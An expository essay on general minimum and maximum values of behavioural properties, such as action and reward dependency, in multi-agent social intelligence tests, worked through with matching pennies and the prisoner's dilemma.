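# General minimum and maximum scores for the behavioural properties of multi-agent tests

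## Environments, line-ups and the agents that fill them

A multi-agent test measures how an agent behaves, or how well it scores, in a task that it shares with other agents. An agent can be anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. Board games, pursuit games, robot football and the small two-player games of game theory all serve as multi-agent tests. In each of them, the result depends on who else takes part. A chess player who wins every game at a school club may lose every game at a tournament under the same rules.

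Javier Insa-Cabrera and José Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, wanted to know which existing games could serve as tests of social intelligence. They defined social intelligence as the ability to perform well among other agents, so being sociable counts only if it brings in reward. They listed properties that a good test should have, such as that an agent's reward depends on who the other agents are. For each game, they worked out the lowest and highest values a property can take over all choices of participants, which are called the property's general minimum and general maximum. Calculating these values requires a description of the game without its players.

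### The environment

Here, an environment is the rules of a game or task. It has a fixed number of numbered slots, each filled by one agent. At each time step, every agent receives an observation, performs an action and then gets a reward, with all agents acting at once. The rules determine which observations, actions and rewards are possible in each slot, and how observations and rewards depend, possibly with some randomness, on what all the agents have done so far. The reward in slot 1 can therefore depend on what happens in slot 2, as it usually does in interesting games.

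An agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, based on everything that has passed through its slot so far. The simplest is the random agent, which chooses each available action with equal probability.

Rewards lie between -1 and 1 at every step. Any other bounded scale can be converted to this one, so no generality is lost. The scale goes back to *Measuring universal intelligence*, in which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn a theoretical definition of machine intelligence into a practical test. They saw that if rewards are never negative and are added up, every agent's total grows as the test gets longer, including the random agent's. If rewards can be positive or negative and are averaged, a tester can choose environments in which random behaviour earns zero, so a positive score shows that an agent did better than random.

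The last part of the description is the division into teams. Two slots belong to the same team if they receive equal rewards at every step. *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives a shorter version of this definition and adds that it must hold "whatever the agents present in the environment". Without this condition, two opponents who draw every game would count as teammates if a draw gives both sides zero reward, because their rewards would always be equal.

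The rules fix the teams, and the agents cannot change them. Alliances are different because agents form them themselves, so two agents in different teams may join forces against a third and later fall out. All members of a team receive the same reward whatever they contribute, just as a footballer who stands still throughout a match would get the same reward as the one who scores. The authors included teams because they thought agents with low social intelligence were unlikely to form alliances, which cooperation would otherwise require.

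Noughts and crosses has two slots and two teams of one slot each, written {{1}, {2}} in the notation of the 2014 paper. The paper gives RoboCup Soccer, a robot football competition, ten slots in two teams, {{1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, {6, 7, 8, 9, 10}}. Neither description refers to a particular player.

### Putting the agents in

A line-up is an ordered list of agents that fills every slot. Suppose there are four agents, π₁ to π₄. The line-up (π₂, π₃) for noughts and crosses puts π₂ in slot 1 and π₃ in slot 2. Swapping them gives a different line-up, and possibly a different result, since the agent in one slot moves first. An agent may also appear twice, as in (π₁, π₁), where it plays against itself. Four agents therefore make sixteen line-ups for this game.

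A line-up pattern leaves one or more slots open. In (π₃, \*) the star marks an open second slot, and putting π₄ there gives the line-up (π₃, π₄). Most of what follows uses patterns to make two comparisons. One puts different agents in the open slot of the same pattern, so any difference in reward comes from those agents. The other puts the same agent in different patterns, so any difference comes from the other agents in the line-up. The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of slots. With the same four agents and one open slot, noughts and crosses has four patterns, and ten-slot football has 4⁹, or 262,144.

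The agents come in two sets. The evaluated agents (Π_e) are those whose behaviour or score the tester wants to measure. The populating agents (Π_o) are those the tester supplies as opponents and teammates. In Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's chess example, the evaluated agents might be the students of a chess club, and the populating agents the ten best players in Spain. The environment is chess itself, which stays the same if the tester replaces those ten players with ten beginners. The two sets may overlap or coincide, as they do when the members of a club play one another.

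The same set of populating agents supplies both opponents and teammates, which can make results harder to interpret. A very able set makes a game harder when its members are opponents and easier when they are teammates. The paper notes in a footnote that two separate sets could be used, but it uses only one.

Later benchmarks also separate the rules of an environment from the agents that fill it, but use other terms. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent games, assigns some player slots to a "focal" population under test and the rest to a "background" population of bots that the focal agents have not met in training. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the same separation to language-model agents.

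### Weights

It remains to say how much each case counts, and for that there are three kinds of weight.

- Weights on evaluated agents settle how much each of them contributes when a tester averages a property over the whole set. The students in the chess club might all count equally, or the regulars might count for more.
- Weights on line-ups settle how much each combination of opponents and teammates counts. They carry over to line-up patterns.
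- Weights on slots settle how much each place counts, such as White and Black in chess. A tester who only cares about play with the white pieces gives that slot all the weight.

To avoid listing a weight for every line-up, the paper gives each populating agent a weight and multiplies the weights of the agents in the line-up. If agent A has weight 0.7 and agent B has 0.3, then in a game with three slots the pattern (\*, A, B) has weight 0.21 and (\*, A, A) has 0.49. This assumes that an agent's weight does not depend on its position. The paper also assumes that a pattern has the same weight in every environment. This deliberately keeps agents and environments separate, because the paper is concerned with agents that can work in many environments. But it rules out some sensible choices, such as giving a chess program a large weight in chess and none in football.

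A case's weight is also different from its probability of appearing in a test. A real test can sample only a limited number of games, each of limited length. A tester may have good reason to sample an unimportant case often, perhaps because it is especially informative, and still give it a small weight in the final score. The extremes of a property are calculated with equal weights on all slots and all line-up patterns. The weights on the evaluated agents and the choice of both sets of agents remain free.

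### Social intelligence as an average

With these pieces in place, the 2014 definition of social intelligence is short. Put the agent π into an open slot of a line-up pattern, let the game run, and take its expected average reward per step in the long run. Then average over patterns, over slots and over environments, using the weights for each:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} w_M(\mu)\sum_{i} w_S(i,\mu)\sum_{\dot{l}} w_{\dot{L}}(\dot{l})\;R_i(\mu[\dot{l}\leftarrow\pi])$$

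Here μ is an environment, i a slot in it, and l̇ a pattern with slot i open. R_i is the long-run average reward in slot i when π fills it. The formula also needs a weight w_M for how much each environment counts, in addition to the slot and line-up weights. If the weights of each kind add up to 1, the result lies between -1 and 1, as the rewards do.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) defined the intelligence of a single agent as its expected total reward, summed over all computable environments with a weight for each. An environment whose shortest description is K bits long has weight 2^(-K), so simple environments count most. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo kept the weighted sum but added slots for other agents, because a random draw from Legg and Hutter's environments almost never produces anything social.

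The authors call their formula a skeleton, which seems right, because it gives no number until someone has chosen the environments, the populating agents and the weights. Poor choices give a poor measure, and the formula allows them, including, for instance, an environment in which the agents never affect one another. The paper therefore goes on to properties that separate good choices from bad ones.

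### Two games

The worked examples use two small games. Each has two actions and two slots in separate teams. The games repeat without end, and from the second round on, each player observes the other's action from the previous round.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The player in slot 1 wins if the coins match, and the player in slot 2 wins if they differ. Each cell gives the reward for slot 1, then for slot 2.

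| | Slot 2: heads | Slot 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Slot 1: heads** | 1, -1 | -1, 1 |
| **Slot 1: tails** | -1, 1 | 1, -1 |

The two rewards always add up to zero. The slots are not interchangeable, so a tester has to look at both. For example, when an agent that always shows tails plays against a copy of itself, it earns 1 in slot 1 and -1 in slot 2 every round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can either cooperate with the other by keeping quiet or blame the other. In the paper's version, the prison terms are 2 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both blame. If only one blames the other, the one who blames serves 1 and the other serves 4. The rewards range from 1 for the shortest term to -1 for the longest, with the rewards for the other two terms evenly spaced between them.

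| | Slot 2: cooperate | Slot 2: blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Slot 1: cooperate** | 1/3, 1/3 | -1, 1 |
| **Slot 1: blame** | 1, -1 | -1/3, -1/3 |

With these numbers, switching from cooperation to blame adds 2/3 to a player's own reward and takes 4/3 from the other player's, whatever the other player does. In a single round, each player therefore does better by blaming, but two players who both blame end up worse off than two who both cooperate. Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. The game is symmetric, so a result for slot 1 also holds for slot 2.

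In both games, a long-run average may not exist, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out for their single-agent version. For example, if an opponent in matching pennies shows heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on, the running average of an agent that always shows heads will swing between roughly 1/3 and -1/3 forever, so the definition gives no score for such a pair.

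Even where the average does exist, it can depend more on the other agents than on the agent being evaluated. For example, suppose an agent for matching pennies starts with heads, repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss. Against an opponent that always shows heads, or one that always shows tails, it loses at most one round and then wins every round, so its long-run average is 1 in either slot, the best possible. Against an opponent that alternates, beginning with heads, it loses every round from the second at the latest, because both switch after each loss. Its average is then -1 in either slot. Against a random opponent, its average is 0.

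So a tester who uses the two constant opponents will give this agent a perfect score, and a tester who uses only the alternating one will give it the worst score. The game's measured properties also depend on the opponents. The agent's reward is the same against either constant opponent, but different against the alternating one. *Pick Your Battles* (2021), a paper on training diverse populations of game-playing agents, makes the general point about performance: in a game with several players, one can only evaluate an agent relative to its opponents. If the same is true of a test's properties, what can we say about matching pennies itself, or about any other environment?

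## The general minimum and maximum

One way to describe a property of a multi-agent test is to give its general range, the interval between its general minimum and general maximum. In matching pennies, for example, a property's value lies within this range whichever agents play, and the two limits are the same for every tester, whatever agents that tester has available. Action dependency and reward dependency, two of the properties that Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define, illustrate this.

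### Action dependency and reward dependency

Action dependency measures how much an agent's behaviour depends on who else is taking part. To measure it for slot i, put the evaluated agent into that slot of one line-up pattern and note everything it does. Then do the same with a different pattern and compare. Action dependency is the average difference over all pairs of different patterns:

$$AD_i(\pi)=\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{\{\dot u,\dot v\}\in P_i}\Delta\big(A_i(\mu[\dot u\leftarrow\pi]),\,A_i(\mu[\dot v\leftarrow\pi])\big)$$

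P_i is the set of pairs, A_i is the probability distribution over π's whole sequence of actions, and Δ measures how much two such distributions differ. A tester with several evaluated agents takes a weighted average over the agents and then averages over the slots.

Reward dependency has the same form but compares the agent's long-run average rewards instead of its actions. Both properties need at least two different patterns, so the tester must supply at least two populating agents in a game with two slots.

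The 2014 paper uses the simplest possible Δ in its calculations, which is 0 if the two things are equal and 1 if they differ. Action dependency is then the share of pairs in which the agent behaves differently, and reward dependency is the share in which it earns a different average reward. The paper's captions and the remarks that introduce its proofs mistakenly describe Δ as 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, which would turn every value x into 1 - x. The proofs themselves use 0 for equal values. Insa Cabrera's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence* (2016), reworks the same material and corrects the description.

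This Δ is crude. An agent that copies its opponent once, in round two, and shows heads in every other round can get the same action dependency as an agent that copies forever. The difference between average rewards of 0.5 and 0.501 counts as much as the difference between -1 and 1. The paper mentions finer measures, such as comparing how often each action occurs, but uses this Δ to calculate the extremes for these two properties.

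### What the search covers

Write c for one choice of evaluated agents, their weights and populating agents, and V(c) for the value that a property takes in a given environment with that choice. The definitions are then:

$$\text{general minimum}=\min_{c}\,V(c)$$

$$\text{general maximum}=\max_{c}\,V(c)$$

The general minimum of a property is its lowest value across every set of evaluated agents, every way of weighting them and every set of populating agents for which the property makes sense. It therefore depends only on the property and the environment.

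The search for the general minimum and maximum keeps the weights on slots and line-up patterns equal, which can affect the result. In a game where the agent in slot 2 decides each round what slot 1 gets, and always gets 0 itself, reward dependency can be as high as 1 in slot 1 but is always 0 in slot 2. With equal weights the general maximum is therefore 1/2, although a tester who only evaluates agents in slot 1 may see a value of 1. The general range thus depends on the weights as well as the environment, as the authors acknowledge. Insa Cabrera says equal weights were chosen to simplify the calculations.

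The thesis also fixes uniform weights on the evaluated agents, while the 2014 paper leaves these weights free. This doesn't change the extremes, because of how averages work.

### The case for extremes

The argument for describing an environment in this way has three premises. The value of a property depends on which agents take part. There is no agreed distribution over agents, meaning no agreed weight for each possible participant. And a claim about the environment alone must hold whoever takes part. If these premises are true, a single value describes only particular agents, and an average describes only a particular distribution. A tester can still describe the environment with an interval that is sure to contain the value, and the general range is the shortest such interval.

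#### Results depend on the participants

*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) provides some early evidence. It puts several agents into an intelligence test built for one. The test takes place on nine randomly connected cells. Two special agents, Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern and leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. An agent collects whatever is in its cell, or splits it with any other agents there. Uncollected rewards lose half their value at every step.

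The experiment included six agents. An oracle knew where Good would go next. A follower moved to Good whenever Good was in a neighbouring cell. A third agent moved at random. The other three (Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning) were standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each agent spent 10,000 steps in each of 100 environments.

When each agent was tested alone, the oracle did very well, the follower averaged a little over 0.5, and the learners slowly approached the follower. The random agent averaged 0, as intended. When all six competed in the same space, the learners fell to the level of the random agent, which itself fell below 0 because the others took most of the positive rewards.

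Strong competition does not explain the learners' collapse. Without the oracle and the follower, the learners still averaged less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps. When the random agent was also removed and the test was extended to 100,000 steps, Q-learning and SARSA came close to 0.2 and QV-learning reached about 0.1.

The paper attributes the poor results to the algorithms storing what they have learned in a table with entries for every situation. Each additional agent can be in any of nine cells, so five additional agents can multiply the number of situations by up to 9⁵, or 59,049. The learners also used settings tuned on the version with one agent, which probably did not help them when there were more.

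The learners also stayed at the random level when they cooperated, with every agent receiving the average reward of all six. Three learners and a random agent did worse under this rule than in competition, perhaps because each agent can learn little about its own last move from an average over four agents. Without the random agent, the learners did slightly better than in competition. SARSA gained the most, although it had performed almost the same as Q-learning in competition.

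However, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues changed the rules each time they changed the line-up, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the other agents. Under the definitions used here, a test with one slot and a test with six are different environments, as are a test with separate rewards and one with shared rewards.

Insa Cabrera later ran a cleaner comparison, in a pursuit game with one prey and three predators on a small board. The predators form a team. On the scale of the experiment, a score of 1 means that they catch the prey every time and a score of -1 that they never do. The agents were a random one and four versions of Q-learning, which differed only in what they tried to increase:

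- their own reward
- the team's reward
- the reward of the worst-off member of the team
- their own lead over the other team.

All the agents in a line-up trained together for 1,500 episodes, and the results are averages over 200 repetitions.

Whether a random agent or a learner scored higher as a single predator depended on the other agents. With two random teammates and a random prey, the random agent scored about -0.15 and the learners about -0.06. With the same teammates and a learning prey, the random agent scored about 0.1 and beat all four learners, the best of which reached about 0.08. With two learning teammates and a learning prey, the random agent fell behind the learners again. Averaged over all line-ups, the random agent came last, with 0.064 against 0.079 to 0.083 for the learners, so the overall average does not show that it came first in one line-up.

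According to the thesis, the random agent succeeded because a learning prey can anticipate a predator that is really chasing it, but has more trouble with three that wander about. This is plausible. The thesis is less convincing when it says that the predators did better against a learning prey than against a random one because the learning prey's movements are easier to predict. Three random predators don't predict anything, and their score also rose, from -0.15 against the random prey to 0.1 against the learning one. The prey must have learned to move in a way that made it easier to catch by accident.

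I would not rely much on that reversal alone, because the gap between 0.1 and 0.08 is only about one catch in a hundred and the figures are levels on training curves. The random agent's change is much larger. It went from catching the prey about 42 times in a hundred to about 55, with the same rules, slot and teammates.

Scores also depend on the environment's rules, including how the players are divided into teams. In the same thesis, five agents played a three-player prisoner's dilemma with rewards from 0 to 9. With all three slots in one team, the random agent averaged 4.30 and beat the learner that pursued its own reward, which averaged 4.02. With each slot in a separate team, the random agent came last with 2.11, and the learners all averaged about 3. Three of these learners were effectively the same agent in this second setup, because an agent's own reward, its team's reward and the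 worst-off member's reward are identical in a team of one. Their averages still differed by 0.05, which gives some idea of the noise.

These experiments measured scores, but the premise is about properties such as action dependency. No experiment is necessary for these properties, because changing the agents in matching pennies can move them from 0 to 1.

#### No distribution to average over

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo considered two alternatives to extremes. One was to include every agent that can be written in some policy language (a programming language for agents). They rejected it because most properties would be difficult or impossible to calculate. More computing power would not solve the whole problem, because if the language allows infinitely many programs, they cannot all have the same weight, and someone has to decide which ones count for more. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo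 mention doubts about how to weight the set of all possible agents.

The other alternative was to use a representative sample of all agents or of some meaningful class of agents. They call this a better approach but did not take it because they wanted a more general picture of the environment itself. A representative sample also has to represent some population. A chess club, a robotics laboratory and a company that sells trading software would each choose a different one, and the rules of a game don't determine which choice is right.

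Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had encountered the same problem in 2012. They argued that a tester who picks opponents at random can compare two agents with each other but cannot build a universal scale. They hoped to solve this with a distribution over agents that evolves from one generation to the next.

#### What an extreme leaves out

The premise that a claim about the environment must hold for all participants is the easiest to reject. People who call a mountain road dangerous have ordinary drivers in mind and don't mean that every driver on it crashes. Someone who has ordinary agents in mind can likewise describe an environment by what usually happens in it, and will find extremes uninformative.

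Suppose reward dependency is above 0.95 in one game and below 0.05 in another for almost every line-up anyone would try, but a few odd line-ups in each game reach the opposite end. Both games have a general range from 0 to 1, so the range doesn't distinguish them. Actual games can also share general ranges. Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma both range from 0 to 1 for action dependency and for reward dependency.

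The paper concedes part of this, noting that a real test has one fixed set of populating agents and that its properties will most probably look quite unlike the calculated extremes. Comparing tests with fixed populations should, it suggests, give a clearer idea of their differences. The paper also narrows the general range by examining how far a good or bad choice of populating agents can raise the minimum or lower the maximum.

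I think the argument for extremes succeeds, but the general range shows only what an environment can bring out with suitable agents. If the general maximum of reward dependency is 0, no choice of opponents will turn the game into a social test, and the tester can stop looking. If it is 1, some agents reach that value or come arbitrarily close, but the tester doesn't know whether such agents are common or rare.

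### Matching pennies worked out

Suppose the only evaluated agent always shows tails, and the tester supplies two agents that always show heads. These two are clones, meaning they count as different agents but behave identically. Slot 1 has two patterns, one with each clone, so there is one pair to compare. The evaluated agent always shows tails in both, so the difference is 0. The same is true in slot 2, so the average action dependency is 0.

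The highest value requires an agent that responds to the other player's actions. One such agent chooses at random in the first round and copies the other player's last action from then on. The tester supplies one agent that always shows heads and one that always shows tails. From round two, the copier always shows heads against the first and tails against the second. Its behaviour differs in the only pair of patterns, in both slots, so action dependency is 1.

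An agent that always shows tails can attain both the minimum and the maximum reward dependency. Against the two clones, it loses every round in slot 1 and wins every round in slot 2. Its reward in a given slot is the same whichever clone it meets, so reward dependency is 0. Against an opponent that always shows heads and one that always shows tails, it gets -1 and 1 respectively in slot 1, and 1 and -1 in slot 2, so reward dependency is 1.

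An agent can show either property without the other. Against one constant opponent of each kind, the copier changes its behaviour, but from round two it wins against both in slot 1 and loses against both in slot 2, so its reward dependency is 0. The agent that always shows tails behaves the same against both opponents but gets different rewards. The fourth case is the agent that repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss. It averages 1 against constant heads and -1 against the alternating opponent.

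| Evaluated agent | Populating agents | Action dependency | Reward dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tails | Two that always show heads | 0 | 0 |
| Always tails | Always heads, always tails | 0 | 1 |
| Copier | Always heads, always tails | 1 | 0 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | Always heads, alternating | 1 | 1 |

Matching pennies therefore allows all four combinations of the extremes. This does not follow from the general ranges alone, because each property's range comes from a separate search, and the agents that maximise one property may score low on another. A tester who wants several properties to be high at once has to find a single choice of agents that makes them all high.

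The clones are convenient, but the minimum values do not depend on them. An agent that always shows tails has an action dependency of 0 whatever its opponents do. A random agent in matching pennies has an expected reward of 0 in every round against any opponent, because it matches and mismatches with equal probability, so its reward dependency is also always 0.

### When one example is enough

Each row of the table is a witness, a specific choice of agents showing that a property can take a given value. Action dependency and reward dependency are averages of zeros and ones, so they can't be below 0 or above 1 in any environment. The witnesses for these properties reach both limits, so 0 is the general minimum and 1 is the general maximum.

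A witness that falls short of the limit gives only a one-sided bound. If the highest reward dependency anyone has found in a new game is 0.8, the general maximum is at least 0.8, but agents that nobody has thought of could reach 0.81 or 1. Similarly, a witness with a value of 0.3 shows that the general minimum is at most 0.3. A range built from witnesses can therefore be narrower than the true range, but it can't be wider.

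Closing the gap requires an argument that covers all agents, and sometimes there is an easy one. Competitive anticipation, another property in the 2014 paper, is meant to capture how much an agent gains when it can predict an opponent. It subtracts the agent's average reward against a random opponent from its average reward against a given opponent, then halves the result to keep it between -1 and 1. If there are several populating agents, the property uses the opponent that gives the highest result.

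In matching pennies, the agent that repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss gets 1 against an opponent that always shows heads and 0 against a random one. Its competitive anticipation is half the difference, or 1/2. This is the maximum, because every agent gets 0 against a random opponent in this game and no agent can average more than 1 against any opponent. With the alternating opponent as the only populating agent, the same reasoning gives a minimum of -1/2. The general range is therefore -1/2 to 1/2, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo found.

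Such an argument may not be available in more complicated environments, and Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo estimated parts of some ranges instead of calculating them formally.

### How few agents suffice

The search runs over sets of every size, but the first lemma in the appendix of the 2014 paper reduces it to the smallest sets for which the property has a meaning. The lemma was written for good and bad choices of populating agents, but it also applies to the general range.

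For evaluated agents, the proof takes one line. Fix the populating agents, and let v(π) be the value of the property when π is the only evaluated agent. For a larger set, whose weights are not negative and add up to 1,

$$\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_e} w(\pi)\,v(\pi)\;\ge\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi_e} v(\pi)\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_e} w(\pi)\;=\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi_e} v(\pi)$$

A weighted average is never below the smallest value or above the largest. If three agents have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, their average lies between 0.2 and 0.9 whatever the weights, and the first and third agents alone give those two extremes. For action dependency and reward dependency, it is therefore enough to search through single evaluated agents.

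Some properties compare evaluated agents with each other, so they need at least two. Fine discrimination, for example, measures how often two evaluated agents earn different rewards in the same pattern. It is a weighted average over pairs, so one pair is enough by the same reasoning. A single agent or pair leaves nothing to weight, so Insa Cabrera's choice of uniform weights for evaluated agents does not change the minimum or maximum.

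The published proof is more gradual. It removes the agent with the highest value, rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, and repeats this until the smallest allowed number of agents is left. According to the proof, the property's value falls at every step. It actually stays the same if all the agents have the same value, but the conclusion still holds.

The lemma also strengthens the complaint that extremes are not typical. The least responsive agent alone determines the general minimum of action dependency, however large the set of evaluated agents.

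The paper also applies this reasoning to the populating agents. The reasoning holds for action and reward dependency in a game with two slots, because each pattern then contains one populating agent. A pair of patterns is therefore a pair of populating agents, and with uniform weights the property is a plain average over such pairs, so the pair with the lowest value can replace the whole set.

With three or more slots, this step can fail because each pattern contains several populating agents, and removing one agent from the set changes the mix of patterns. For a given open slot in a three-slot game, two agents make four patterns, half of which contain the same agent twice. Ten agents make a hundred patterns, and only a tenth of those contain the same agent twice.

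In a small example game, three agents each decide every round whether to give, and each agent's reward is the share of the other two who gave. Afterwards they see only how many of the others gave, not which ones. Swapping the other two agents therefore never changes anyone's reward, so (\*, A, B) and (\*, B, A) always give the evaluated agent the same average reward. With two populating agents there are six pairs of patterns, and this swapped pair is one of them, so reward dependency in this game can't be higher than 5/6.

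With three populating agents there are 36 pairs of patterns and three swapped pairs, so the limit rises to 11/12. Agents that give with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 reach it, because no two patterns bring the same reward unless one is the other with its agents swapped. With m populating agents, the limit is

$$1-\frac{1}{m(m+1)}$$

Each additional agent raises the limit, which comes as close to 1 as one likes but never reaches it. A tester who used the smallest possible set of agents would wrongly report a general maximum of 5/6. Strictly speaking, this game has no general maximum. The definition would have to use the lowest value that no choice of agents exceeds, which is 1.

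The results for action and reward dependency in matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma hold because both games have two slots. In the pursuit game, which has four, a value calculated with the smallest set of populating agents is still attainable. Unless that value is the property's logical limit, proving that it is the general minimum or maximum requires a separate argument about larger sets.

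## The worst and best choice of opponents and teammates

In the general range, every choice varies at once, but a tester controls only the choice of populating agents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also calculated the Left and Right ranges, which show how far this choice alone can lower or raise a property.

### The tester chooses first

Suppose a tester wants reward dependency to come out low whoever is evaluated. For each set of populating agents, the tester looks up the highest value that any evaluated agents can reach, and then picks the set for which this highest value is smallest. The result is the Left maximum. With V for the value of the property and w for the weights on the evaluated agents,

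$$\text{Left maximum}=\min_{\Pi_o}\;\max_{\Pi_e,\,w}\;V(\Pi_e,w,\Pi_o)$$

A tester who wants a high value does the reverse. For each set of populating agents, this tester looks up the lowest value that any evaluated agents can bring about, and picks the set for which it is largest:

$$\text{Right minimum}=\max_{\Pi_o}\;\min_{\Pi_e,\,w}\;V(\Pi_e,w,\Pi_o)$$

The Left range runs from the general minimum to the Left maximum, and the Right range from the Right minimum to the general maximum.

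In both formulas, the tester chooses the opponents first, and the evaluated agents can then be anything, including agents built for exactly those opponents. Public benchmarks often work this way, with the designer publishing a set of opponents and developers submitting any agents they like. A Right minimum of 0.6 means that some set of opponents guarantees a score of at least 0.6, whichever agents are evaluated. If the Left maximum is 0.3, there is another set against which no agent can score above 0.3. Both guarantees would be easier to achieve if the tester could see the evaluated agents first and tailor the opponents to them.

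The two ends of the Left range can come from different sets of populating agents, and so can those of the Right range. The paper's description of them as the most restricted ranges a tester can obtain suggests instead that a single set produces each range. Suppose only two sets are available. With set A the property lies between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on which agent is evaluated, and with set B it lies between 0 and 1. The Left range is then 0 to 0.5, with its minimum from B and its maximum from A. The Right range is 0.3 to 1, with its minimum from A and its maximum from B. Neither set produces either range, and a tester who chose A expecting values near 0 would get none below 0.3.

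The paper calculates Left and Right ranges only for properties that run from 0 to 1, where higher values count as better. Properties that run from -1 to 1, such as competitive anticipation, describe the kind of social behaviour an environment favours, so neither end of their range is better.

The tester's choice makes no difference for some properties. Strict total grading, for example, measures how often three evaluated agents form a strict ranking when they play one another in pairs. In a game with two slots, the evaluated agents fill both and the populating agents never play, so the Left and Right ranges are the same as the general range, which is 0 to 1 in both matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma.

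### Reward dependency in the two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, the tester can fix reward dependency at 0 by choosing two clones that always cooperate. Whatever the evaluated agent does, it has the same experience with either clone, so it earns the same average reward.

The property equals 1 for any evaluated agent when one opponent always cooperates and another always blames. Against the cooperator, the agent gets 1/3 each time it cooperates and 1 each time it blames, so its average lies between 1/3 and 1. Against the blamer, it gets -1 or -1/3 in each round, so its average lies between -1 and -1/3. These intervals don't overlap, so no agent can earn the same average against both opponents.

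The Left range is therefore just the value 0, and the Right range just the value 1. These values show that the tester alone can decide where a test ends up in the general range of 0 to 1. The general range by itself doesn't show whether the tester or the evaluated agents decide this.

This result does not depend on the crude measure that counts any difference as 1. The paper also suggests dividing the difference between two rewards by the sum of their sizes, |a - b| / (|a| + |b|). That ratio is always 1 when one reward is positive and the other negative, as they are here. If we take half the plain difference instead, the guaranteed minimum drops to 1/3, because the two averages are at least 2/3 apart. They are exactly 2/3 apart for an agent that copies its opponent's last move, which averages 1/3 against the cooperator and -1/3 against the blamer.

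Matching pennies has the same general range, and clones again lower the Left maximum to 0. Its Right minimum is also 0, because a random player averages 0 against everyone. Excluding the random player from the evaluated agents would not change this, because an agent that shows heads in round one and then plays at random has the same average.

The Right minimum separates the prisoner's dilemma from matching pennies, which the general range could not do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent's action changes a player's reward twice as much as the player's own action does, so a determined opponent always has more influence on that reward. In matching pennies, a player can make the opponent's choice irrelevant by tossing a fair coin.

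The tester has no such guarantee for action dependency in either game, because an agent can always make the same move. The Right minimum is 0, as it is in any environment where an agent can ignore what it observes. The exception would be a game where other agents can take actions away from it, as when one robot footballer knocks another over.

### Opponents that make everyone equal

Fine discrimination compares the rewards of two evaluated agents. The worst opponent for it is an equaliser, against which every agent obtains the same long-run average reward, so a test with an equaliser as the only opponent gives every agent the same score.

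The equaliser in matching pennies is the random player, which holds every opponent to an average of 0. The Left maximum of fine discrimination is therefore 0.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo only conjecture the same result. They describe an opponent that cooperates while the evaluated agent's average is below 0 and blames while it is above 0, and they expect this to pull every average to 0.

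The sketch needs one more step to become a proof. When the opponent cooperates, the agent's reward is 1/3 or 1, and when the opponent blames, it is -1/3 or -1. If the opponent cooperates whenever the agent's running total is 0 or less and blames otherwise, a total at or below 0 rises by at most 1 and a positive total falls by at most 1, so the total stays between -1 and 1. After n rounds, every agent's average reward is therefore within 1/n of 0.

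This opponent repeatedly cooperates once and then blames three times against an agent that always blames. It cooperates in three of every four rounds against an agent that always cooperates. Using these frequencies as probabilities gives a simpler equaliser that needs no running total. It cooperates with probability 3/4 if the agent cooperated in the previous round, and 1/4 if the agent blamed.

To see why this works, let b_t be 1 if the agent blames in round t and 0 if it cooperates, and let q_t be the probability that the opponent cooperates in that round. From the table of rewards, the agent's expected reward in round t is

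$$r_t=\tfrac{4}{3}\,q_t-1+\tfrac{2}{3}\,b_t$$

The opponent's rule says that q_{t+1} = 3/4 - b_t/2. Putting this into the formula for the next round gives

$$r_{t+1}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,\big(b_{t+1}-b_t\big)$$

Blaming therefore gains the agent 2/3 in the current round and loses it 2/3 in the next, so almost everything cancels when we add up the rounds. If the opponent also cooperates with probability 3/4 in round one, the expected total after n rounds is 2/3 times the probability that the agent blames in the last round. This total is always between 0 and 2/3, so the expected average goes to 0 as n grows. The luck in individual rounds also averages out, so the actual average goes to 0 with probability 1.

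Every agent thus earns 0 against this opponent in both slots, since the game is symmetric. The Left maximum of fine discrimination is 0, as the paper conjectured. The long-run average exists even for agents whose average would oscillate forever against other opponents.

#### The general result

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced zero-determinant strategies, a class of strategies for repeated two-player games that depend only on the previous round. Some of them set the opponent's expected payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma whatever the opponent does, as *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) explains. More generally, a player can use them to enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, which *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* presents as the core of the proof. Extortion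 strategies, which belong to the same class, do not fix the other player's payoff but secure an unequal share for the player who uses them.

*The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) shows that an equaliser of this class can impose any value from the payoff for mutual blame to the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is -1/3 to 1/3 with the rewards used here. The simple opponent above generalises to cover this range. If it cooperates with probability p after cooperation and p - 1/2 after blame, for any p from 1/2 to 1, every agent averages 4p/3 - 1.

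An agent that always blames never averages less than -1/3, and an agent that always cooperates never averages more than 1/3. Any kind of equaliser must give both agents the same average, so that average has to lie between -1/3 and 1/3.

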